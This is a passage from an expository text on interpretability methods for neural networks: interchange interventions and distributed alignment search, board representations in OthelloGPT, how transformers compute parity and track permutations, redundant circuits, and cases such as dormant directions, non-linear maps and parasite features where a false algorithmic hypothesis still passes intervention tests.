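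The alignments also worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues learned one for the lower-bound check on only the interval from $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on the interval from $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first and 95% on the second, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy. We'd expect this of a yes-or-no variable, since it doesn't depend on particular prices. The alignment for both bounds still reached 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In a LLaMA network with random weights, the search reached at most 69%, roughly the score from always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero on the transfer tests.

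The evidence against the interval model is narrower than the evidence for the boundary checks. The bounds come before the price in the prompt, and the search started at the price. The low score is therefore evidence only that no single location from the price onwards holds the whole interval. Alpaca could still store the bounds at their own tokens and read them from there.

### Does a variable hold only its own value?

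Even a perfect score for the lower-bound check wouldn't show that Alpaca stores only a yes or no, because a location that held both the price and the lower bound could also pass. Similarly, a location in BERT passed the test for an entailment relation although it contained information about individual words.

Geiger and colleagues got the opposite result with the same-or-different puzzle, in which a network must classify whether two pairs of items show the same relation. Their network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and worked on items it had never seen in training. An algorithm with one equality variable for each pair matched the first layer perfectly, but IIA was at most 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third. The network therefore seems to keep the two equality results separate only in the first layer, before it combines them.

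A yes-or-no value could fit into a single dimension. But in the network with 16 neurons per layer, one dimension per variable gave 88%, and reaching 100% took eight per variable. Eight dimensions can hold more than a yes or no, so Geiger and colleagues looked inside the part of the state that they had matched to the first pair's equality variable.

Suppose the base is (circle, circle, star, star) and the counterfactual begins with (moon, moon). If the matched part holds the identities of the first two items, we should be able to copy only the first one into the base. The network would then compare a moon with a circle and change its answer from yes to no. If the matched part holds only the result of the comparison, there is no separate identity to copy. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to find the first item's identity, but its IIA never exceeded 51%, with chance at 50%. The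 failed search doesn't prove that the identities are absent, but the same method did find such parts in BERT.

An equality variable can still leave out detail. In their later paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand, with two neurons that represent the difference between the first two inputs, one for positive differences and one for negative. Both neurons are zero if the inputs match. Otherwise, one neuron holds the size of the difference, and the high-level model treats all these sizes as the single value "different".

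### The right squares in the wrong code

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the board or the rules.

An obvious high-level model has one variable for each square, with the values black, white and empty. The researchers needed non-linear probes to read these values well from the network's internal state. Linear probes, which look for fixed directions, got only about 75% of the squares right.

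Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the 64 variables but changed the values to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. These are the accuracies in the best layer:

| Probe | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
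| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The network therefore doesn't need to represent their colours. This also explains why the first linear probes did badly. A direction that stands for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction tracks black. Empty squares are the same whether discs are labelled by colour or by player. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73% over a full game, close to the actual result.

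To check that the network uses this code, Nanda and colleagues pushed its internal state along the new directions, for example from "yours" to "mine" on one square. They then checked the predicted moves against the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the state alone. A more complicated method from the original study, based on the non-linear probes, gave 0.12.

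The original study was therefore right that the network tracks the board, but its choice of values made the representation look more complicated than it is. An interchange intervention might not reveal this mistake. If it is Black's turn in both the base and the counterfactual, copying "black" and copying "mine" have the same effect. If it is Black's turn in the base but White's in the counterfactual, a black disc in the counterfactual is "yours", and copying that value into the base should produce a white disc. So the intervention can distinguish the two codes only when the player to move differs between the base and the counterfactual.

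Models other than OthelloGPT also learn board variables. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

OthelloGPT also has a variable for which discs the latest move flipped, which a programmer might leave out because the current board already includes the result of the flips. Nanda and colleagues found directions for these flipped discs. When they subtracted the direction for one of them, the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

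The board model fits less well towards the end of a game. From about the 30th move, the network often has the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than it has a completely correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board directions still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network still uses the board. It may combine two methods whose importance varies from position to position.

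### When a model fits only some inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, the high-level model might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account that often happens to agree with the network. Pîslar and colleagues raise this problem with graded scores such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which don't show whether the failures are confined to particular inputs. The cliques that Geiger and colleagues used for natural language inference identify the inputs that a model fits, but they allow no failed swaps.

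Pîslar and colleagues instead combine several high-level models and assign each input to one of them. Their procedure works like this:

1. For each candidate model, test the swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions.
2. Rank the inputs by how well their swaps match the candidate's predictions. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
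3. Keep the largest group that any candidate achieves, and assign those inputs to that candidate.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs. Any that no candidate can explain go to the trivial model, which has no intermediate step.

They define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Lowering the threshold makes a hypothesis stronger but less accurate, and this definition lets them measure that trade-off.

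In one test, Pîslar and colleagues used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate 64 logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". One algorithm works out the part in brackets and then applies the outer "not". Another first moves the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns the formula into "X or not Y". They tested variables from both algorithms in layer 10. When they required every swap to succeed, no single variable covered more than about half of the formulas, but some combinations of two covered 75% or 88%. Combinations also did better on the three-number sums at thresholds of 90% or more.

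At an IIA threshold of 80%, every candidate covered all 64 formulas, so reaching 80% on this task is no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

Some of the improvement is guaranteed because the procedure starts with the largest group that any single model can cover and then adds to it, so only the size of the gain is informative. The procedure also groups inputs by which swaps worked, and the inputs in a group need not have anything else in common. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothesis that sorts the sums into groups by the size of x, which would predict how the network handles a new sum, but their search doesn't look for such rules. Li and colleagues got further with "(p and q) or r" because they could describe the group that fitted, and the description pointed to a missing variable.

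### Is there a right level of description?

Descriptions at different levels of detail often don't conflict. Sun and Toneva illustrate this with six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and two use counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer, made 100 variants of each one, and used the networks' internal states to score how hard it was to tell two algorithms apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different algorithms at a fine level of detail but versions of the same algorithm at a coarser level. Sun and Toneva conclude that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level, so it can't be unique.

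Whether one variable acts directly on another also depends on which variables the causal model includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies photographs of people. If "young" is the only variable, its whole effect on the photograph is direct. If we add grey hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them, and if we add every visible feature, no direct effect remains. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

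Rival descriptions at the same level are a more serious problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tried to match one network, which computed "X or Y but not both", to two different arrangements of logic gates. They found perfect alignments for both arrangements, 159 in total. In a larger set of experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Larger networks had more alignments, and networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer.

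Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The pragmatic one is to accept several explanations as long as each helps us predict or control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The other is to set stricter standards. Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that theorists don't agree on which definition of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stronger definition, in which each rule in the high-level model must match its own part of the network, but they leave open how often real examples would meet it.

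In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use the same-or-different puzzle to show how permissive the usual definition can be. Suppose a system has two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later depends on it. D2 computes the final answer from all four items in one step. We can still recover whether the second pair matches by comparing D1 with D2, so we can translate between this system and the model with two equality variables. But to act as if the first pair didn't match, we would have to rewrite the rule for D2 as well as replace the value stored in D1.

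Geiger and colleagues accept that such a system implements the two-equality model in a minimal sense, but they don't think every implementation gives a good explanation. In their view, a good explanation depends on what we want to know, which is usually how the network will behave on new inputs. The most exact model isn't always best for predicting this. If a network treats one pair of different items as the same, we could write that exception into the high-level model and fit the network perfectly. A simpler model without the exception might predict more about other inputs, and it also lets us describe the network's answer for that pair as a mistake.

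One example is a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child has a general variable for sameness, the same procedure should also work for arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the variable was at best "same face" or "same shape". Alpaca's lower-bound check has passed a modest version of this test, since the alignment found for one price interval also worked on another.

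## The assumption that computation proceeds in discrete steps

After choosing the variables, a person writing an algorithm usually orders the operations so that each finishes before the next begins. INFER compares two nouns, then looks for "not", then gives its answer. Transformers don't work this way, although most computer programs and people working on paper do.

A transformer's fixed stack of layers processes all the positions in a text at once. Within a layer, the attention heads work side by side, and their outputs go into the residual stream as one sum with the MLP's:

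new state = old state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) contrast this description with step-by-step pseudocode. No term in the sum marks a step as finished. The numbers are also continuous, so one layer can move the state partway towards a result and later layers can move it further.

When GPT-2 small added three numbers, the scores for the partial sums changed gradually from layer to layer. Pîslar and colleagues take this as a sign that the network doesn't pass through discrete computational states. But each score is an average over many inputs, so it would also change gradually if the network switched abruptly at different layers for different inputs.

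A transformer's layers run in order, but unlike the later steps of a program, they can't always use a result that has already been computed. The shallow layers can't use a result that forms in the deeper layers, even when they process later words. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with research on Google's Gemma 2. In a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to the bank, the network interprets "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers can't use that result when they process the next question, so the network may still answer that he will probably find an ATM there.

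### Two ways to find the parity of eight bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string 10110100 has four 1s, so its parity is 0.

We can find it from left to right in eight steps, updating a running parity after each bit. The values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. We can also work by pairs, in three levels:

1. Find the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits: 1, 0, 1, 0.
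2. Combine these results in pairs: 1, 1.
3. Combine the last two: 0.

Both methods combine two values seven times, but the second does several combinations at once. They also create different intermediate values:

| Parity of bits | Left to right | By pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–4 | yes | yes |
| 1–3, 1–5, 1–6, 1–7 | yes | no |
| 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 5–8 | no | yes |

Swapping the parity of bits 1 to 4 can't tell the methods apart, because both compute it. Suppose instead that we have found a location that might hold either the parity of bits 1 to 6 or the parity of bits 5 and 6. With 10110100 as the base, these are the outputs we should get after copying that location from two counterfactual inputs:

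| Counterfactual input | If it holds bits 1–6 | If it holds bits 5–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 00110100 (first bit changed) | 1 | 0 |
| 00111100 (first and fifth bits changed) | 0 | 1 |

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show that both methods work for a wide class of operations, including the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They construct a recurrent network that combines k items in k steps, and a feedforward network that combines them in pairs, using log₂ k layers. If a network has only one hidden layer, the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with k. Training may not produce either construction, though the researchers found partial evidence of the sequential solution in trained recurrent networks.

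A transformer can also avoid both methods. One layer can attend equally to all the bits to count the 1s, and its MLP can then convert the count to 0 or 1. The network never computes the parity of any part of the string.

### Shortcuts to automata

Parity is the job of a two-state automaton, and the method of pairs extends to every other automaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that for any automaton with |Q| states and any input length T, some transformer computes all T states correctly with:

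- depth O(log T)
- embedding dimension O(|Q|)
- MLP width O(|Q|²)

O(log T) means that the number of layers grows at most in proportion to log T. The proof treats each input symbol as a table that gives the next state for every possible current state. The tables for two neighbouring symbols combine into one table for both, so a transformer can combine symbols 51 and 52 without knowing the state after symbol 50. Seven rounds of combining are enough for 100 symbols, because each round doubles the number of symbols a table can cover, and 2⁷ is 128.

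Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow at all. The exceptions include automata that track every possible reordering of five objects. With reasonable limits on width and numerical precision, no fixed number of layers can handle these at every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and complexity theorists believe they are different. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes following a chess game in certain notations as another problem of this kind.

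Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new inputs of the same length. The networks can't have memorized the answers, since training covered at most a million of the possible inputs. They needed more layers for the more complex automata, as the theory predicts, but training was unstable.

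The networks' errors on parity suggest that they may have learned to count the 1s and then convert the count into an answer. Accuracy fell when strings contained an unusual number of 1s or were longer than those in training. A network that counts should fail this way, because its MLP did not convert such counts during training. An LSTM, which updates its state after every bit, made no such errors. The researchers call counting a possible explanation and don't claim that their networks follow the proofs.

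A transformer may also fail to learn the structure of a task at all. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) describes a task that requires combining inputs in groups of three, level by level. The trained transformer did no better than a network that received only the sum of the inputs. The correct procedure gets 100% accuracy, but the transformer got 75% to 80% on shallow trees and about 68% on trees with six levels.

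### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, directly tested whether language models simulate step by step. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to read a sequence of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Before looking inside the networks, they wrote down four candidate algorithms and predicted what each would look like in their experiments. One algorithm applies the shuffles from left to right, one per layer, and another finds the answer in a fixed number of layers.

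The networks matched neither of these. Some matched an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring shuffles as the method of pairs does. Others first computed the parity of the final order, which is whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps would produce it. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and these networks then narrowed down the rest with something like the associative algorithm.

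Their main intervention was prefix patching. They changed the first shuffle, which changes the final order, then restored the network's original state at the first few positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. If the network worked from left to right, the number of positions they had to restore would grow by one per layer. In the associative algorithm it doubles, because each layer combines stretches twice as long as the layer before. These are the main differences they found between the two kinds of network:

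| Evidence | Associative | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix patching | positions needed roughly double per layer | similar, but restoring too few gives answers with the wrong parity |
| Probe for parity | fails, at least until the last layer | succeeds from earlier layers |
| Attention | tree-like pattern in later layers | some early heads attend to odd shuffles |
| Training | parity and full order improve together | parity improves first |
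| Longer sequences | both fail at the same length | parity stays right for longer |

The case against left-to-right simulation is strong. Pythia-160M, the main model Li and colleagues study, has 12 layers, so at one shuffle per layer it could handle only about 12 of the 100 shuffles. The evidence for the two replacement algorithms is good but less specific. Li and colleagues note that each pattern is necessary for its algorithm but not sufficient. Prefix patching shows how far information about the first shuffle has moved, but not what each location holds. A stricter test would be to patch in the combined effect of, say, four shuffles from another sequence and predict the exact order that results.

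Networks with the same design, trained on the same task, could learn either mechanism, sometimes when only the order of the training data differed. GPT-2 models were about evenly split. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-first one otherwise. When the pretrained Pythia models were first taught to predict parity, they consistently learned the parity-first mechanism instead. The associative networks generally performed better on longer sequences.

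### Partial answers that add up

A natural algorithm for completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" is to look up the Colosseum and then select its country. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B instead adds up the contributions of four mechanisms:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
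- Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs also raise the scores of many countries.

"Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation raise its score. The subject heads act without information about which fact the sentence requires. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

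In the researchers' example, a network decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, which passes both tests, but −0.5 for 4 or 9, which pass only one. The two tests don't have to happen in any particular order.

Most of the evidence comes from converting each component's output directly into logits. This measures what the component adds to the answer, but misses any effect it has through later components. The four mechanisms may therefore depend on each other more than the sums suggest.

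### When several components can do the same step

Redundancy is harder to reconcile with a list of steps. Mueller (2024) explains the problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have broken it. If we remove either rock, the bottle still breaks, so testing the rocks one at a time suggests that neither was a cause. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

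The backup heads in indirect object identification (IOI) resemble Billy's rock in the variant. Which component carries out step 2 of an algorithm can depend on what we have already removed, and on the input. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. Later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and they sometimes overcompensated.

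The original version, in which two sufficient causes act at once, may be less common. Mueller acknowledges that the effects of components usually add, so each one makes a measurable difference, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model.

Chen and colleagues seem to have found something close to this in GPT-2. They searched for small sets of connections that could do the IOI task with all other connections set to zero, and penalized the search for reusing connections. Two of the resulting sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. They also found a set of just three connections, and could still find another good set after ruling out any one of the three.

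But the second set did not make up for the loss of the first. When the researchers removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second set's connections. Either the 96 connections the sets share matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is removed. The result shows that many small parts of GPT-2 can be made to do the task, but it doesn't show that both sets do it separately in the intact network.

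*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in language models from three families, more than one group of neurons could be enough to produce the same behaviour. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things was removed from each of four models, the same search found no effective replacement.

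### Causal dependence without timing

Defenders of hand-written algorithms can reply that a high-level model does not describe timing. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), one variable directly affects another if changing the first, with all the others held fixed, can change the second. The paper's theory also allows models with loops. One of its examples simplifies bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, to a model that omits the swaps and whose solutions are the sorted lists.

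Much of a hand-written algorithm can still hold when a network doesn't follow its steps in order. We can draw INFER with the comparison of nouns and the check for "not" as parallel branches, so it doesn't matter which the network finishes first. In addition networks that resolve carries later than the written algorithm does, each digit still depends on a carry. For factual recall, we can give each possible answer one score from the subject and another from the relation, and add them. A high-level model can also hold if the components that implement it aren't unique. Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying a sequence worked in the same way, and they got a similar result for subject-verb agreement in a smaller experiment.

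However, the two methods for parity remain different hypotheses even if we ignore time. In one, the parity of the first six bits depends on the parity of the first five, while the other computes neither value. The claim that a network updates a running state is therefore a claim about which values depend on which, and the permutation experiments count against it.

To run an interchange intervention, we also have to choose where in the network to intervene. If the network stores several copies of a variable, we have to swap them all, and if it computes the variable at different layers for different inputs, no single layer will always work. We can intervene on a larger part of the network to cover these cases, but a larger part is more likely to contain other variables too. Adding branches and continuous variables to the algorithm has a similar drawback, because a more flexible algorithm is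 easier to fit, so a high score is weaker evidence for it.

### Where the steps are real

A recurrent network computes in steps, one for each symbol it reads. For an LSTM that counts brackets, "after the third symbol" refers to an actual stage of the computation.

A transformer also computes in discrete steps when it writes out its reasoning. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and the shallow layers can use the tokens already written. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down intermediate states and favour recent tokens, the networks solved parity perfectly, even on longer strings and strings with unusual numbers of ones.

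But the answer may not depend on a step the model has written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models follow the written procedure and use shortcuts at the same time, with the two pathways meeting in later layers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that such redundancy explains why removing part of the written reasoning often barely affects the answer. In the arithmetic experiments with Olmo-3, however, the model seemed to rely on the carries it had written.

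Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a model's answer contradicted a step in its written reasoning. They asked Gemini 3, an older Google model, to pick a number for them to guess. In its reasoning it chose 42, but when they guessed 42, it answered "lower".

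## When a wrong hypothesis passes the intervention test

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that some part of a network's state can control the output as a hand-written algorithm predicts, at least on the pairs tested. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the network itself uses that part to hold the algorithm's variable. But several have constructed cases in which the interventions succeed even though the network doesn't seem to use the variable at all.

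A wrong hypothesis is more likely to pass when the alignment is learned. DAS searches among infinitely many directions for one whose swaps give the right answers, and it cannot reject a direction that gives them for an irrelevant reason.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap along some direction can change the output only if the base and the counterfactual differ along that direction and later parts of the network respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part differs between inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network. The other could affect the output but is normally the same for every input, so they call it dormant.

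Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the number to the output. Suppose the base is 3 and the counterfactual is 7, and we swap along the diagonal between the first two units, leaving the third alone:

1. The base state is (3, 0, 3) and the counterfactual state is (7, 0, 7).
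2. In the first two units, the states differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the swap adds 2 to each unit.
3. The new state is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

The swap uses a difference in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one, and so gives exactly the right answer without changing the unit that carries the number.

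Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). The MLP of layer 8 lies between the heads that send the position signal and the name movers that read it, but it seemed to play no significant part in the circuit. They used DAS to find a single direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden values that would make the network act as if the two names were in the other order. A matrix turns these values into 768 numbers before they reach the rest of the network, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on it.

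They measured how much of the logit difference each swap removed. Above 100%, the network prefers the wrong name on average:

| Part swapped | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that nothing downstream uses. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test (127.5%), and the researchers regard it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

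The MLP direction would have failed a test based on IIA, though, because it changed which name the network favored in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference as the better measure because several components of the circuit send the same signal, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer. That is reasonable, but it means their GPT-2 example shows a misleading partial effect rather than a perfect score.

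#### Is it wrong to use such directions?

A 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others, several of whom had developed DAS, disputes the word "illusion". According to *Parasite Features*, they argue that later layers don't necessarily use everything that earlier layers output, so a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that have no effect. Including such directions doesn't by itself make an alignment wrong.

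The three-unit network illustrates their point. We can split its state for the input 3 into (1.5, 1.5, 0), which contributes 3 to the output, and (1.5, −1.5, 3), which contributes 0. In this description, the diagonal carries the number and everything else cancels out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP's values with those of the residual stream. They also expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and consider it implausible that all these MLPs contain pairs of real representations that cancel.

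The reply shows that disconnected directions are not always a fault, but it is less convincing about the result in GPT-2. If the MLP stored the order of the names along the learned direction, removing the part of that direction that later layers don't use should not have weakened the swap.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

DAS allows only rotations of the internal state. Networks may also store variables in curved or otherwise non-linear forms, so it is tempting to allow any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that the test then becomes empty, because every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

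1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second one, if we ignore rounding.

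The proof works by turning the alignment into a lookup table. Take a network that adds three digits, and the hypothesis that it computes x + y first:

1. Every input has its own state, so we can choose a map that writes a code for the entire input into every coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to work out x + y, or anything else about the input.
2. We assign one coordinate to x + y and swap it. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual is (4, 5, 6), this coordinate now holds a code for (4, 5, 6), while the others still hold codes for (1, 2, 3).
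3. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can decide which network state it stands for. The algorithm's answer is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we pick a state that makes the network output 12.
4. We do the same for every other mixture, with a new state each time. We can't run out, because each answer has a continuous range of states and the mixtures can be listed one by one.

The map alone combines 9 with 3, so the network only has to output 12 when given a suitable state.

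#### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the same-or-different puzzle, rotations found the two equality variables easily in the first layer but not in the third, as is familiar. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the variables were. The IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

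They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps scored 100% on the intervention test with untrained models of every size, although untrained models can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The scores for rotations followed the model's progress much more closely.

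Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. With rotations alone, we can miss variables that a network uses, but nobody has a principled rule for how much more freedom to allow. They find it natural to trust rotations here because the scores with rotations rise as the model learns, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

### Parasite features

Requiring the map to be linear is not enough either. *Parasite Features* shows this with a made-up rule of English in which the gender of the subject determines the number of the verb:

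- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

No competent language model follows this rule. But suppose we add one neuron to a model that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The model's behaviour can't change. The model also has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two. If b is the base state, s the counterfactual state, d the direction that detects gender and v the direction that steers the verb, at right angles to d, the swap is:

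new state = b + (s·d − b·d)(d + λv)

When the two subjects have the same gender, the difference s·d − b·d is small and the verb doesn't change. When the genders differ, the swap pushes the state along v, and the map can make λ large enough to change the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and prove that one exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along d compared with the spread within each group.

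Plain DAS must use the same direction to measure the difference and to apply it, so the map can't amplify the push in this way. A second proof shows that rotations can still produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

Real models don't need an added neuron because they already represent gender. In Pythia-1B, the researchers trained maps on such sentences, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates, and found strong effects in many layers. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the same kind of map multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation alone matched the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 13, so ordinary DAS may also have found a parasite feature there.

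#### A carry that can be worth 3

Unlike the gender rule, the carry in two-digit addition is a serious hypothesis. Searches using rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1 8B, but with the slightly more flexible map, the researchers could control the answer as the school procedure predicts, most reliably in layer 20. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81.

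They then kept the same sums and trained new maps for false versions of the procedure, in which the carry changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If the carry changes the answer by 3, the same swap should turn 91 into 88. No method of addition works like this, yet every version reached an IIA of at least 96.6%. Evidently, a map can be trained to turn the difference between sums with and without a carry into almost any change in the answer, so the success with 10 is no evidence that Llama uses a carry.

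Two further checks agree with this:

- The researchers removed the two-dimensional part of the state that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. Later components might have made up for the loss, so this check alone isn't conclusive.
- They moved the state to points all over this two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the answer stayed the same. To change the answer by 10, they had to move the state along the other diagonal.

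For comparison, the same kind of plot for real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B shows singular and plural subjects already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output.

These results remove one piece of evidence for carrying, but the researchers note that Llama might still represent a carry in a non-linear form.

### Which safeguards catch which errors

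Testing on new inputs is a good way to expose a lookup table. In their main IOI experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences, but the names could be the same as in training. When they used entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This is encouraging, because the map must have relied on something the model had learned.

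Testing on new inputs doesn't expose parasite features, however. The false carries passed the intervention test on sums held out of training. In another experiment on Llama, the researchers trained a map so that the topic of a sentence, entertainment or food, controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The map still worked with new nouns and adjectives, making the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. A parasite feature generalizes because it links two things that are really in the model. Here, the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that controls the answer, but the connection between them is false.

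The best defence against a wrong hypothesis passing the test is to test deliberately false algorithms alongside the real hypothesis. The altered carries were one example, and the CausalGym control that trained DAS to produce the words "dog" and "give" was another. A false algorithm should share as much as possible with the real hypothesis, including its inputs, its location in the network and the form of the map. If the false algorithm scores about as well, the real hypothesis's score is little evidence that it is correct. Untrained networks are a useful control for the same reason, but testing on them could fail to reveal a parasite feature that depends on directions the network learns in training.

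#### Networks with a known algorithm inside

We could judge these methods better on networks whose algorithm we already know. Researchers can make such a network by training it on the swaps themselves (interchange intervention training), as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT. This lets them choose both the algorithm and the location of each variable.

Sutter and colleagues did this with two formulas that always give the same answer:

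- (p and q) or (q and r)
- q and (p or r)

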